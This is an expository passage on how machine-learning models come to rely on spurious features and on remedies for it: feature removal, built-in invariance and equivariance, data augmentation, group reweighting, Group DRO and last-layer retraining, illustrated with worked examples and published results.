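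Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of erasing each of two features from a language model's internal representation. One was an artificial "!!" that they had added mostly to examples with one label. The other was the share of words the two input sentences have in common, which is needed but not sufficient to determine the label. Erasing the "!!" barely affected accuracy, but erasing word overlap took about 300 rounds and caused a large drop in accuracy on the rarer combinations of overlap and label.

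Balancing the data, so that each label is equally common with and without the feature, generally helped more than erasing the feature. But a model trained on balanced pairs with high overlap still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, which require different knowledge. For such features, the developer needs more examples of the difficult combinations, such as double negation.

Reliance on "not" is also harder to test than reliance on a director's name. A tester can swap the name and see whether the answer changes. Changing "not" often should change the answer, so the tester has to vary the rest of the sentence instead, which introduces new difficulties. On high-overlap sentence pairs where the second does not follow from the first, one model scored 93.6% on ordinary examples and 56.2% on a challenge set. The challenge set relied on passives and words like "probably", which were rare in such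 pairs in the training data, so part of the gap may reflect unfamiliar grammar.

### Will the relation change, and who can say?

Question 2 determines whether removing a feature can help at all. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* for methods that remove information about a patient's group, such as sex or race, from a model's representation. They call removal *effective* if ordinary training would have used that information, and *harmless* if it loses nothing useful for prediction at test time. Removal can be effective only if the group helps predict the label in the training data beyond what the signs of disease show, and harmless only if the group does not do this in the test data. These conditions cannot both hold if the two datasets have the same distribution, so a test set from the same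 source as the training data cannot show the benefit of removing a spurious feature.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe three ways in which a group and a diagnosis can become linked:

- Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages, so the disease looks different in the images.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group.
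- Software that extracts diagnoses from reports makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

They want a domain expert to judge each link separately. The same kind of link may be legitimate in another case. Jones and colleagues note that known physiological differences can make a disease more common in one population, or make it look different there. A model that ignored such a difference would lose real medical information.

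The choice of expert matters because people judge relevance by different standards. In their full sample of 287 papers, Bell and Wang found that 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalises, 36% by its relevance to the task, 28% by whether it causes harm and 18% by whether a human would use it. Some papers used several standards. All four count against the metal token on a chest X-ray, but they can disagree about other features. They also found that papers rarely specify the settings to which a correlation should generalise. A developer should therefore write down the intended hospitals, scanners and patients before asking an expert about question 2.

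Question 3 covers both whether anyone recorded the feature and whether a model can detect it in the input. A developer can check the second by training a classifier to predict the feature. Jones and Glocker found that such classifiers recognised a patient's sex with an AUC of up to 0.986 from chest X-rays, but only 0.642 from retinal photographs. The two researchers then mislabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Disease models lost no statistically significant accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. As the AUC rose, they lost more accuracy on the mislabelled group. A feature that the model can hardly detect is therefore less urgent to investigate.

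### What removal can cost

Removing a feature can hurt even when the core features determine the answer completely. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a small calculation. The right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so it adds no information. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2.

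Many sets of weights fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model learns 2z₁. With s, it learns z₁ + s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Substituting the formula for s gives 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so the model with s has the correct weight for z₂ and a badly wrong one for z₃.

| Test input | Right answer | Model without s | Model with s |
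|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing s hurts people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps those who differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the spurious feature against the label does not determine which effect is larger, because that depends on the core features too.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether a person wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was a record of whether the person wore earrings. The networks had only 1,000 labelled photographs. The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy, self-training, in which a model given the earring record labels 50,000 further photographs, and a model without the record learns from those labels as well as the original 1,000.

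| Group | Share of people | With the record | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the record of earrings lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, so whether it was worthwhile depends on which accuracy matters more. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the experiment did not remove every trace of the feature.

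In a test on online comments, hiding words such as "gay" lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing that word and rose by 19 points on harmless ones. Removing one feature can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed a record of hair colour, the lipstick model became more sensitive to earrings. In another test, with pairs of digits, the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as training data increased, so these harms matter most when labelled examples are scarce.

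### Adapting an unstable feature to each setting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues against discarding unstable features, whose relationship to the label changes between settings. A model could relearn that relationship in each new setting, even without new labels. The paper's method uses the core features to guess the labels in the new setting, then uses those guesses to learn how the unstable feature relates to the label there.

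The coloured digits from the ZIN example show how this works. Shape matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, but suppose colour matches it only 10% of the time in the new setting. A developer who doesn't know this guesses every label from shape. Among digits whose colour suggests "one", the share of "one" guesses is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30. The developer can observe this figure and correct it for the known error rate of the guesses:

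(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10.

This recovers the true 10%, so the developer learns to predict the opposite of what the colour suggests, which is right 90% of the time. The general formula uses the accuracy of the guesses on zeros and on ones in place of the two values of 0.75.

The proof requires that the core feature keep the same relation to the label, that it predict the label better than chance in the new setting, and that the core and spurious features be independent once the label is fixed. Negation words violate the independence condition because their effect depends on the rest of the sentence. In simulated data much like the digits, ordinary training scored 9.9%, a method that used only the core feature scored 74.9%, and the adapted model scored 89.2%. The adapted model also scored 88.6% on data that violated the independence condition, so the condition may be stricter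 than necessary.

Gains on real images were smaller. Adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and on a medical dataset all the methods did about equally well after tuning. The approach makes it less harmful to call a feature unstable, but it needs unlabelled data from each new setting and a reliable stable predictor, so somebody still has to identify the stable features.

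### A current case from infrared microscopy

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that is relevant but not sufficient. The researchers imaged 51 sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients at ten infrared wavelengths, which reveal the tissue's chemistry. They then stained the same sections with the usual pathology dye and photographed them in colour. This gave 9,639 matched tiles, 31% of them with tumour. They trained the same type of network on each kind of image and averaged the results over 15 random divisions of the patients.

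The network trained on stained tissue classified 83.9% of test tiles correctly and the infrared network 76.4%, although the infrared images contain more information. When another network translated the infrared images into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those reached 83.2%. The infrared classifier had relied almost entirely on the spectrum, the pattern of absorption across the ten wavelengths. Retraining it on tiles that were each averaged into a single spectrum, with no spatial detail, changed its test accuracy by less than half a point. The same procedure lowered the stained-tissue network's accuracy by more than 20 points.

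The spectrum reflects the proteins, nucleic acids and lipids in the tissue and carries over reasonably well to new patients, so it is not a spurious feature like a hospital's token. But it already fits most training tiles, so training does little to make the network learn the tissue's structure. Oh and colleagues tried eleven standard methods for countering shortcuts, and these gained between 2.0 and 4.0 points.

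| Approach | Gain in test accuracy, by method |
|---|---|
| Altering the training images at random | 2.0 and 3.3 points |
| Penalising features that are unstable across simulated environments | 2.7 and 2.8 points |
| Giving more weight to difficult or unusual examples | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 4.0 points |
| Suppressing simple features, or neurons tied to particular examples | 2.4, 2.6 and 3.6 points |

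Oh and colleagues explain that several of these methods penalise the whole spectrum, which risks losing its useful part along with the misleading part. The two are hard to separate without prior knowledge. For the methods that reweight examples, they suspect that the spectrum is so easy to learn that the model goes back to relying on it during training.

The figures are uncertain because there were 14 patients, and the 95% intervals extend five to seven points or more either side of most averages. The environments were created by adding noise to the images, not from real differences between instruments, so the methods that compare environments had no new information to use. Pathologists labelled the tissue from the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images.

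Adding a second view worked better than suppressing the spectrum. A model that combined the infrared images with the artificial stained images reached 84.7%. Training the translator requires matched pairs of images, which many fields do not have. The combined model also leaves some of the infrared information unused. For about 6% of the tiles, only infrared models gave the correct class.

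## Building a known rule into the model

At level 1, a developer knows that a certain change to the input, such as mirroring a bird photograph, should never affect the answer, and designs the model so that it never does. This guarantee is stronger than any other level's because it comes from the design and holds whatever the training data contain. But it covers only the changes the developer chose, and if the rule is wrong, the model will still follow it strictly.

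### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be an input, g a transformation such as a reflection, and gx the transformed input. A model f is *invariant* to g if

f(gx) = f(x) for every input x.

It is *equivariant* if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way:

f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x.

A classifier that names the bird in a photograph should be invariant to reflection, so that it gives the same name when the picture is flipped. A program that traces the bird's outline should be equivariant, so that the outline flips with the picture. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the example of a molecule, where rotation leaves the energy unchanged but rotates the forces on the atoms.

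Designers usually work with a *group* of transformations. The reverse of any transformation in the group is also in the group, and so is the result of applying any two in a row. Reflecting a picture and leaving it unchanged form a group of two. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group of four, and rotations by any angle form an infinite group.

Most networks are not equivariant to rotation unless someone designs them to be. Many contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of an arrow with coordinates (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A half turn makes the arrow (−1, −1), and ReLU changes that to (0, 0). If ReLU were equivariant to rotation, the output would also have made a half turn, to (−1, −1).

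### Averaging over the transformations

The simplest way to make any model invariant is to run it on every transformed version of the input and average the results:

F(x) = the average of f(gx) over all g in the group.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "waterbird" and gives its mirror image 0.5. If we average each image's score with its reflection's, the photograph gets (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The mirror image also gets 0.7, because its reflection is the original photograph.

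Averaging a model's scores over a set of transformations makes the result invariant to them only if the transformations form a group. Suppose a model scores a picture 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Averaging over all four rotations gives 0.6, whichever of these angles the picture starts at. Averaging over only the picture and its quarter turn gives (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 if the picture starts upright, but (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4 if it starts at 90°.

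Exact averaging runs the model once for each transformation, so it is slow for large groups and impossible for infinite ones. A faster method, *canonicalization*, first turns every input to a standard pose and then runs the model once. Lippmann and Hamprecht warn that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the standard pose. For example, if a nearly perfect sphere has one tiny dent, the dent determines the pose, and moving it slightly barely changes the shape but can rotate the pose by a large angle.

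### Sharing weights inside the network

Designers can also build the symmetry into each layer. A convolutional network does this for shifts by using the same small filter at every position. For example, if the filter subtracts from each pixel the one to its left, a row of pixels 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 gives the responses 0, 5, −5, 0, 0. Shifting the pixels one place to the right, to 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, also shifts the responses one place, to 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, so the layer is equivariant. If the network then keeps only the largest response, it gets 5 in both cases, so the final output is invariant. Until that last step, the layers have information about position and can learn that a bill belongs next to a head.

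A *group-equivariant layer* extends this to other transformations. For quarter turns, the network learns each filter once and applies it in four orientations, producing four maps of responses. Turning the picture by 90° turns each map and reorders the maps in a fixed way. Later layers preserve this pattern, and the last step combines all positions and orientations.

A common design for handling rotations by any angle uses arrows as internal features instead of separate numbers. It avoids the problem with ReLU by multiplying each whole arrow by a factor that doesn't depend on the arrow's direction.

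The rule has to hold through to the final output. Ugail and Mehmood (2026), in *Symmetry-Structured Neural Completion of Islamic Geometric Patterns from Sparse Control Geometry*, built a system that completes star-shaped ornaments by choosing which lines to draw. Even if a network scored all lines that rotate into one another equally, selecting a fixed number of top-scoring lines could keep some of them and drop the rest. Their system therefore accepts or rejects such lines as a set, which guarantees a symmetric ornament for any input. When they removed part of the input, an unconstrained version became less accurate and broke the symmetry. Retraining it on damaged inputs restored much of the accuracy, but not exact symmetry.

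### What the design guarantees

A model built to be invariant to a transformation g satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. *Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) demonstrates this with networks trained only on points in one plane. An ordinary network failed when the test points could lie anywhere in three dimensions, while an equivariant network's errors did not depend on orientation.

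This guarantees consistent predictions, but they can still be wrong. A classifier that is invariant to reflection can mislabel both a photograph and its mirror image. The design also doesn't protect against anything outside the chosen transformations. In Waterbirds, the water behind a bird is still water after a reflection, a shift or a rotation, so a classifier that uses only the background can be invariant to all three and still have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A convolutional network trained on the stars and moons can't easily use their position, but it can still count white pixels.

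### How much data a symmetry saves

If a pattern repeats twelve times around a circle, one labelled point determines the answer at eleven others. A model built to be invariant to this repetition should therefore need about a twelfth as many examples. For some simpler kinds of model, theorists have derived a reduction equal to the size of the symmetry group, which is twelve here. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, looked for the same reduction in small neural networks, which that theory doesn't cover.

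Adly scattered points over a ring and divided the ring into n identical "petals" with gaps between them. The label recorded whether a point lay in a petal, and 5% of labels were wrong at random. Rotating the points by 1/n of a full turn leaves their correct labels unchanged. Adly compared a network that averaged its output over all n rotations with a plain network of the same size, counting how many training examples each needed before at least three of five training runs reached 80% accuracy.

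With twelve petals, the invariant network needed 400 examples and the plain one needed 6,400, a ratio of 16 compared with a predicted 12. The training set size doubled at each step, so the ratio could only be a power of two.

The task gets harder as n grows, because the petals get narrower. Adly therefore defined the exchange rate as a comparison between the two networks:

exchange rate = the slope of log₂(examples for the plain network / examples for the invariant network) plotted against log₂ n.

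A rate of 1 means that doubling the number of rotations doubles the ratio between the amounts of data the two networks need, as the theory predicts. The estimate was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05, but this interval ignores differences between training runs. A stricter interval, from a replication with new random seeds, runs from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. Another run with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an interval too wide to show the direction of the effect. The results favour a saving on this task but do not establish its size.

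Adly also replaced up to 30% of the training labels with labels from a pattern without the symmetry, and the rate stayed between 1.12 and 1.28. But this noise affected only the labels, so the true pattern remained exactly symmetric. We can't infer from this experiment what happens when the rule is only roughly true, as with the two halves of a face.

The invariant network needs fewer examples but roughly the same amount of computation, because it processes n rotated copies of each example.

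### Teaching the rule by augmentation

*Data augmentation* teaches a network the same rule through its training data. The developer adds transformed copies of the training examples, with suitable labels, and trains an ordinary network on the enlarged set. This discourages the network from violating the rule but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Unlike learning an invariance from measured pairs, augmentation requires the developer to know the transformation already.

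The network usually learns the rule only approximately. *SEIS* (2026) measured how well the deeper layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network, preserve the effect of geometric changes such as rotation. Augmentation raised the score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

Some rules are easier to teach a model than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 3D shapes stored as sets of points. It learned to ignore shifts and changes of size with few augmented copies. Rotations took more copies, and combinations of these changes were harder still. Transformations that distort angles were hardest, and accuracy on them stayed lower even with many copies.

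Santos-Escriche and colleagues also found that the learned invariance partly held for changes larger than those in training. For rotations, they traced this to the network's attention step, which compares points by multiplying their coordinates. Rotating the whole shape doesn't change the ordinary dot products between points, so the network can learn to rely on them.

Adly's replication included an augmented network. The table gives the number of examples needed to reach 80% accuracy. A dash means the network never reached 80%, even with the largest training set.

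| Petals | Invariant network | Augmented network, one run per test point | Augmented network, averaged over rotations at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 8 | 800 | – | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | – | 1,600 |

Augmentation usually works much better than the middle column suggests. Adly's training procedure averaged the scores of all the rotated copies before comparing them with the label, so no single copy's scores had to be right. Ordinary augmentation compares each copy's scores with the label separately. The last column matches the invariant network exactly because averaging in both training and testing is the same calculation that the invariant network performs. A developer who has already trained a network can still make it exactly invariant to a small group of transformations by averaging its scores over the transformed copies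 at test time.

### Does built-in symmetry still pay at large scale?

With enough data and computing power, a network might learn the symmetry by itself, and the special design would only slow it down. Researchers have tested this mainly on physical problems, where the symmetries are exact.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. At every computing budget they tried, the equivariant version had about half the error of the standard one. When data were scarce, the standard version caught up if it trained on augmented data for thousands of passes. However, they measured the budgets in arithmetic operations, and training times for two models with the same budget could differ by up to tenfold.

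Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in a known rule grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. When data are the limiting factor, the error is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data, so a larger β means that extra data reduce the error more.

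| Network | Rotation symmetry | β | Error divided by, with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Not built in | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| EGNN | Built in, using arrows | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.75 | 5.6 |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers should build symmetry into a model rather than leave the model to learn it. But the last three networks in the table all have rotation symmetry built in, and their β still ranges from 0.39 to 0.75. The smallest improvement in β is from the plain network to EGNN. Much of the improvement must therefore come from other differences, such as how much geometric detail each network handles.

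They also tried two softer methods on the plain network. With augmentation, the gap between it and eSEN kept growing as computing power increased. A penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change how quickly error fell with computing power, and it made each training example take about six times as much computation.

Several leading scientific models have nevertheless moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a final module that was equivariant to rotations and shifts (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also handles the other molecules that proteins bind to. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that simplifying the old module had reduced accuracy only modestly, and that its special geometric features were awkward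 for general molecules. They found that the new design did not need built-in symmetry for rotations and shifts, so they left it out to keep the network simple. The new module still receives randomly rotated and shifted structures, so AlphaFold 3 gave up the rule only in part.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks without built-in symmetry matched the best equivariant ones at predicting how atoms interact. In *Zatom-1* (2026), a molecular model without built-in rotation symmetry learned more slowly and scored lower than an equivariant version of the same design. Lippmann and Hamprecht advise against any general rule. They point out that equivariant networks are often slower on standard hardware and harder to tune. They also cite experiments in which augmentation gave better accuracy on small datasets,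 but the equivariant model improved faster as data were added.

A model designed to follow the rule exactly may be worth some extra computation if an answer that changes with orientation would be a serious fault. Augmentation is easier to try first when a small inconsistency is harmless.

### Deleting an input

Removing an input is another way to impose an exact rule. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a table of patient data, where the column z records the hospital and x is all the other columns. If we remove z, changing the hospital alone can't change the prediction, so f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for any two hospitals z and z′.

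But the other columns may contain the same information. Suppose hospitals A and B have 500 patients each, and 40% are ill at A but 4% at B. The table also records which scanner was used for each patient. Hospital A uses scanner 1 for 90% of its patients and hospital B uses it for 10%, whether or not they are ill.

| Scanner | From A | Ill | From B | Ill | Share ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
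| 1 | 450 | 180 | 50 | 2 | 36.4% |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 450 | 18 | 7.6% |

With the hospital column, the model could separate patients into groups with risks of 40% and 4%. Without it, the model can still use the scanner to separate them into groups with risks of 36.4% and 7.6%, which preserves 80% of the original difference. The scanner is a *proxy* for the hospital. If hospital B later moves all its patients to scanner 1, a model that relies on the scanner will estimate their risk as 36.4% when it is 4%.

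Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. If three columns each identify the right hospital 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote identifies it 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time. The problem is worse with images. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital from the X-ray itself almost every time, so deleting a hospital column would have removed very little of the information about the hospital.

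Also deleting every proxy can remove core features. A patient's age may reveal the hospital if one of the two hospitals treats mostly older people, but age may also affect the risk of pneumonia. If a classifier can still predict the deleted column from the remaining ones, deletion has not hidden the feature. Even when deletion works, the developer should remove the column only from the model's inputs and keep it in the dataset, because it is needed to measure worst-group accuracy.

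### When the rule is wrong

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180° gives a 9. A classifier that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label, so it can classify only one of them correctly. If a test set consists of 6s and the same 6s turned upside down and labelled "9", the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however much data it trains on.

When a rule holds only within limits, augmentation is a better choice than building the rule exactly into the model. For example, a developer can add copies of digits turned by up to 15°, which doesn't make a 9 look like a 6. An exact rule can't be limited to small angles. If a model's answer never changes under a 15° turn, it can't change under twelve such turns in a row either. Together they make a half turn, which makes a 9 look like a 6.

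A rule can also be wrong because the model lacks an input. Objects fall downwards, so turning a scene on its side changes what happens next. Brehmer and colleagues note that their collision problem is symmetric under rotation only if the direction of gravity is an input that rotates with the scene.

Adly tested a wrong symmetry with a network that averaged over the right number of rotations but at the wrong angles. With four petals, for example, the steps were 63° instead of 90°, so for a point in the middle of a petal, two of the four rotated copies fall in the gaps, where the correct label is the opposite. This network's exchange rate was −0.77, compared with 1.28 for the right symmetry, and the interval for the difference excludes zero.

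In the summary, Adly goes further and calls the wrong symmetry worse than no constraint. The figures support this only weakly, because the interval for the wrong symmetry compared with the plain network runs from −1.93 to 1.48. Testing a wrong symmetry is still worth copying, because if a deliberately wrong rule of the same size helps as much as the intended one, the benefit does not come from the symmetry. Physicists have many other tests for wrong models, though Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, warn that none can confirm that a model is right.

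Developers can also build in an unsuitable rule without noticing. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) studies learning methods that treat all directions in feature space alike. These methods are rotation invariant in the sense that rotating all the training and test inputs together leaves their predictions unchanged. Rotation replaces the original features with mixtures of them, such as a blend of age and blood pressure. The symmetry belongs to the learning method, and the finished model may still respond to every feature.

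This class includes any network whose first layer connects every unit to every input, if its starting weights favour no direction and it trains by ordinary gradient descent. That layer multiplies the inputs by weights and adds up the results. When the inputs rotate, the learned weights rotate with them, and the sums stay the same.

This becomes a handicap when only a few features matter. Warmuth and colleagues consider d features, of which only one determines the label, apart from random noise with variance σ². The training set contains m copies of a set of d inputs at right angles to one another, each copy with fresh noise in its labels. They prove that the average error of any rotation-invariant method is at least

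((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m),

on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. With 100 features, σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples, m is 10 and the minimum error is 0.09. Someone who knew which feature mattered could fit that one alone, with an average error of about 0.001.

When only one of 100 features determines the label, a rotation-invariant method can't favour the explanation that the other 99 are noise, because it must do equally well when the label depends on a mixture of all 100. In a finite sample, some of those 99 will correlate with the label by chance, and the method learns these correlations as fast as the real one.

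Warmuth and colleagues prove that some simple methods without this symmetry do much better. One replaces each weight with the product of two numbers and trains both, so small weights grow more slowly than large ones. If training stops early enough, the model has learned the relevant feature and little of the noise. A developer who expects only a few of many features to matter should therefore choose a method that favours using few of them.

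## Recording a known spurious feature and training with the labels

At level 2, the dataset has a column that records the spurious feature, such as the background or the hospital. A developer can design a network to ignore image shifts but can't write an exact rule for ignoring backgrounds. Instead, the developer can use the column to sort the examples into groups and change how much each group counts in training. The finished model doesn't need the column to make predictions.

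### Balancing and reweighting the groups

The simplest method is to discard examples until all groups are the same size. With groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 photographs, this leaves 10 per group, or 40 of the original 1,000. Reweighting keeps every photograph and changes how much each one counts.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, derive the weight in one line. Let x be the picture, y the label and z the background. The training data follow

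p(x, y, z) = p(z) × p(y | z) × p(x | y, z).

The developer wants the same kinds of picture within each group, but with a background that gives no information about the label. This means replacing p(y | z) with p(y):

p_balanced(x, y, z) = p(z) × p(y) × p(x | y, z).

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the weight for each example, p(y) / p(y | z).

| Group | Photographs | Share of this label overall | Share of this label on this background | Weight | Weighted count |
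|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 490 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 490 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 250 |

On the weighted data, the classifier that looks only at the background drops to 50% accuracy, while the bird classifier and the mixed one tie at 95%. Training breaks this tie because it also penalises misplaced confidence. When the bird is hidden, the background now matches the label only half the time, so a confident prediction based on it has a higher loss on average than a prediction of 50%.

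The groups come out equal here only because both labels and both backgrounds are equally common. In the real Waterbirds training set, 3,498 landbirds are on land and 184 on water, while 1,057 waterbirds are on water and only 56 on land. The same formula turns these counts into about 2,729, 953, 288 and 825, respectively. Waterbirds then make up 23% of the pictures on each background, the same as their overall share.

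Reweighting makes training depend heavily on a few examples. In the small dataset, 20 photographs carry half the total weight. The 1,000 weighted photographs are worth only about 78 equally weighted ones by a standard formula, which divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. The method also needs examples in every group, because no weight can make up for having no waterbirds on land.

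*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes balancing as competitive when group labels are available. It also tests several ways of choosing a smaller training set without those labels, using ten benchmarks. Models trained on random subsets of Waterbirds kept high average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell. Favouring difficult examples sometimes weakened the spurious correlation but did not reliably make the trained model robust.

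### Training for the worst group

Groups of equal weight can still differ in difficulty. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, therefore minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of the average loss ℓ(θ; x, y) in group g.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and these weights start out equal and always sum to 1. Each training step has three parts:

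1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a small step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Change the network by θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ, the usual training step multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. With η_q = 0.1, that group's weight rises to 0.289 and the others fall to 0.237 each. Groups whose losses stay high gain weight until the network improves on them.

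Sagawa and colleagues compared this with reweighting on three datasets. One is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Another is MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are common in contradictions.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
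|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Better weights would not always solve this. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which no fixed weights lead to the solution with the lowest worst-case loss. That solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any weighted average gives 1.0. This can happen because a neural network's loss is non-convex, with many separate minima. For convex losses, suitable weights exist.

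Group DRO needs strong *regularization*, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. Without them, a large network can memorise every training example, which brings the loss in every group to nearly zero. The worst group's loss is then about as low as the average, so training to reduce it barely changes the network. Reweighting has the same problem, because a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by 25.

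Sagawa and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to raise the coefficient of the penalty on large parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was to stop training early.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
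| CelebA, ordinary training | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

When a network can't fit every training example, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got 35.7% of the smallest group's training pictures right, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Regularization therefore hurts the small groups under ordinary training but helps them under Group DRO. The strong penalty didn't help the language model on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

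Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

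Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. Recording the feature for every training example and repeating the training to tune the settings add more work than this. Group DRO is still a standard comparison. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists it at 74.5% in the worst group and 78.9% on average for CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays.

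### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on normal pictures and on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Backgrounds that match in training | Worst group, normal pictures | Worst group, grey background |
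|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised the birds once the misleading backgrounds were gone. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the last layer, which combines the features that the earlier layers extract. Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), therefore keeps the earlier layers of a normally trained network and replaces the last one. The developer fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small dataset with groups of equal size, which takes minutes.

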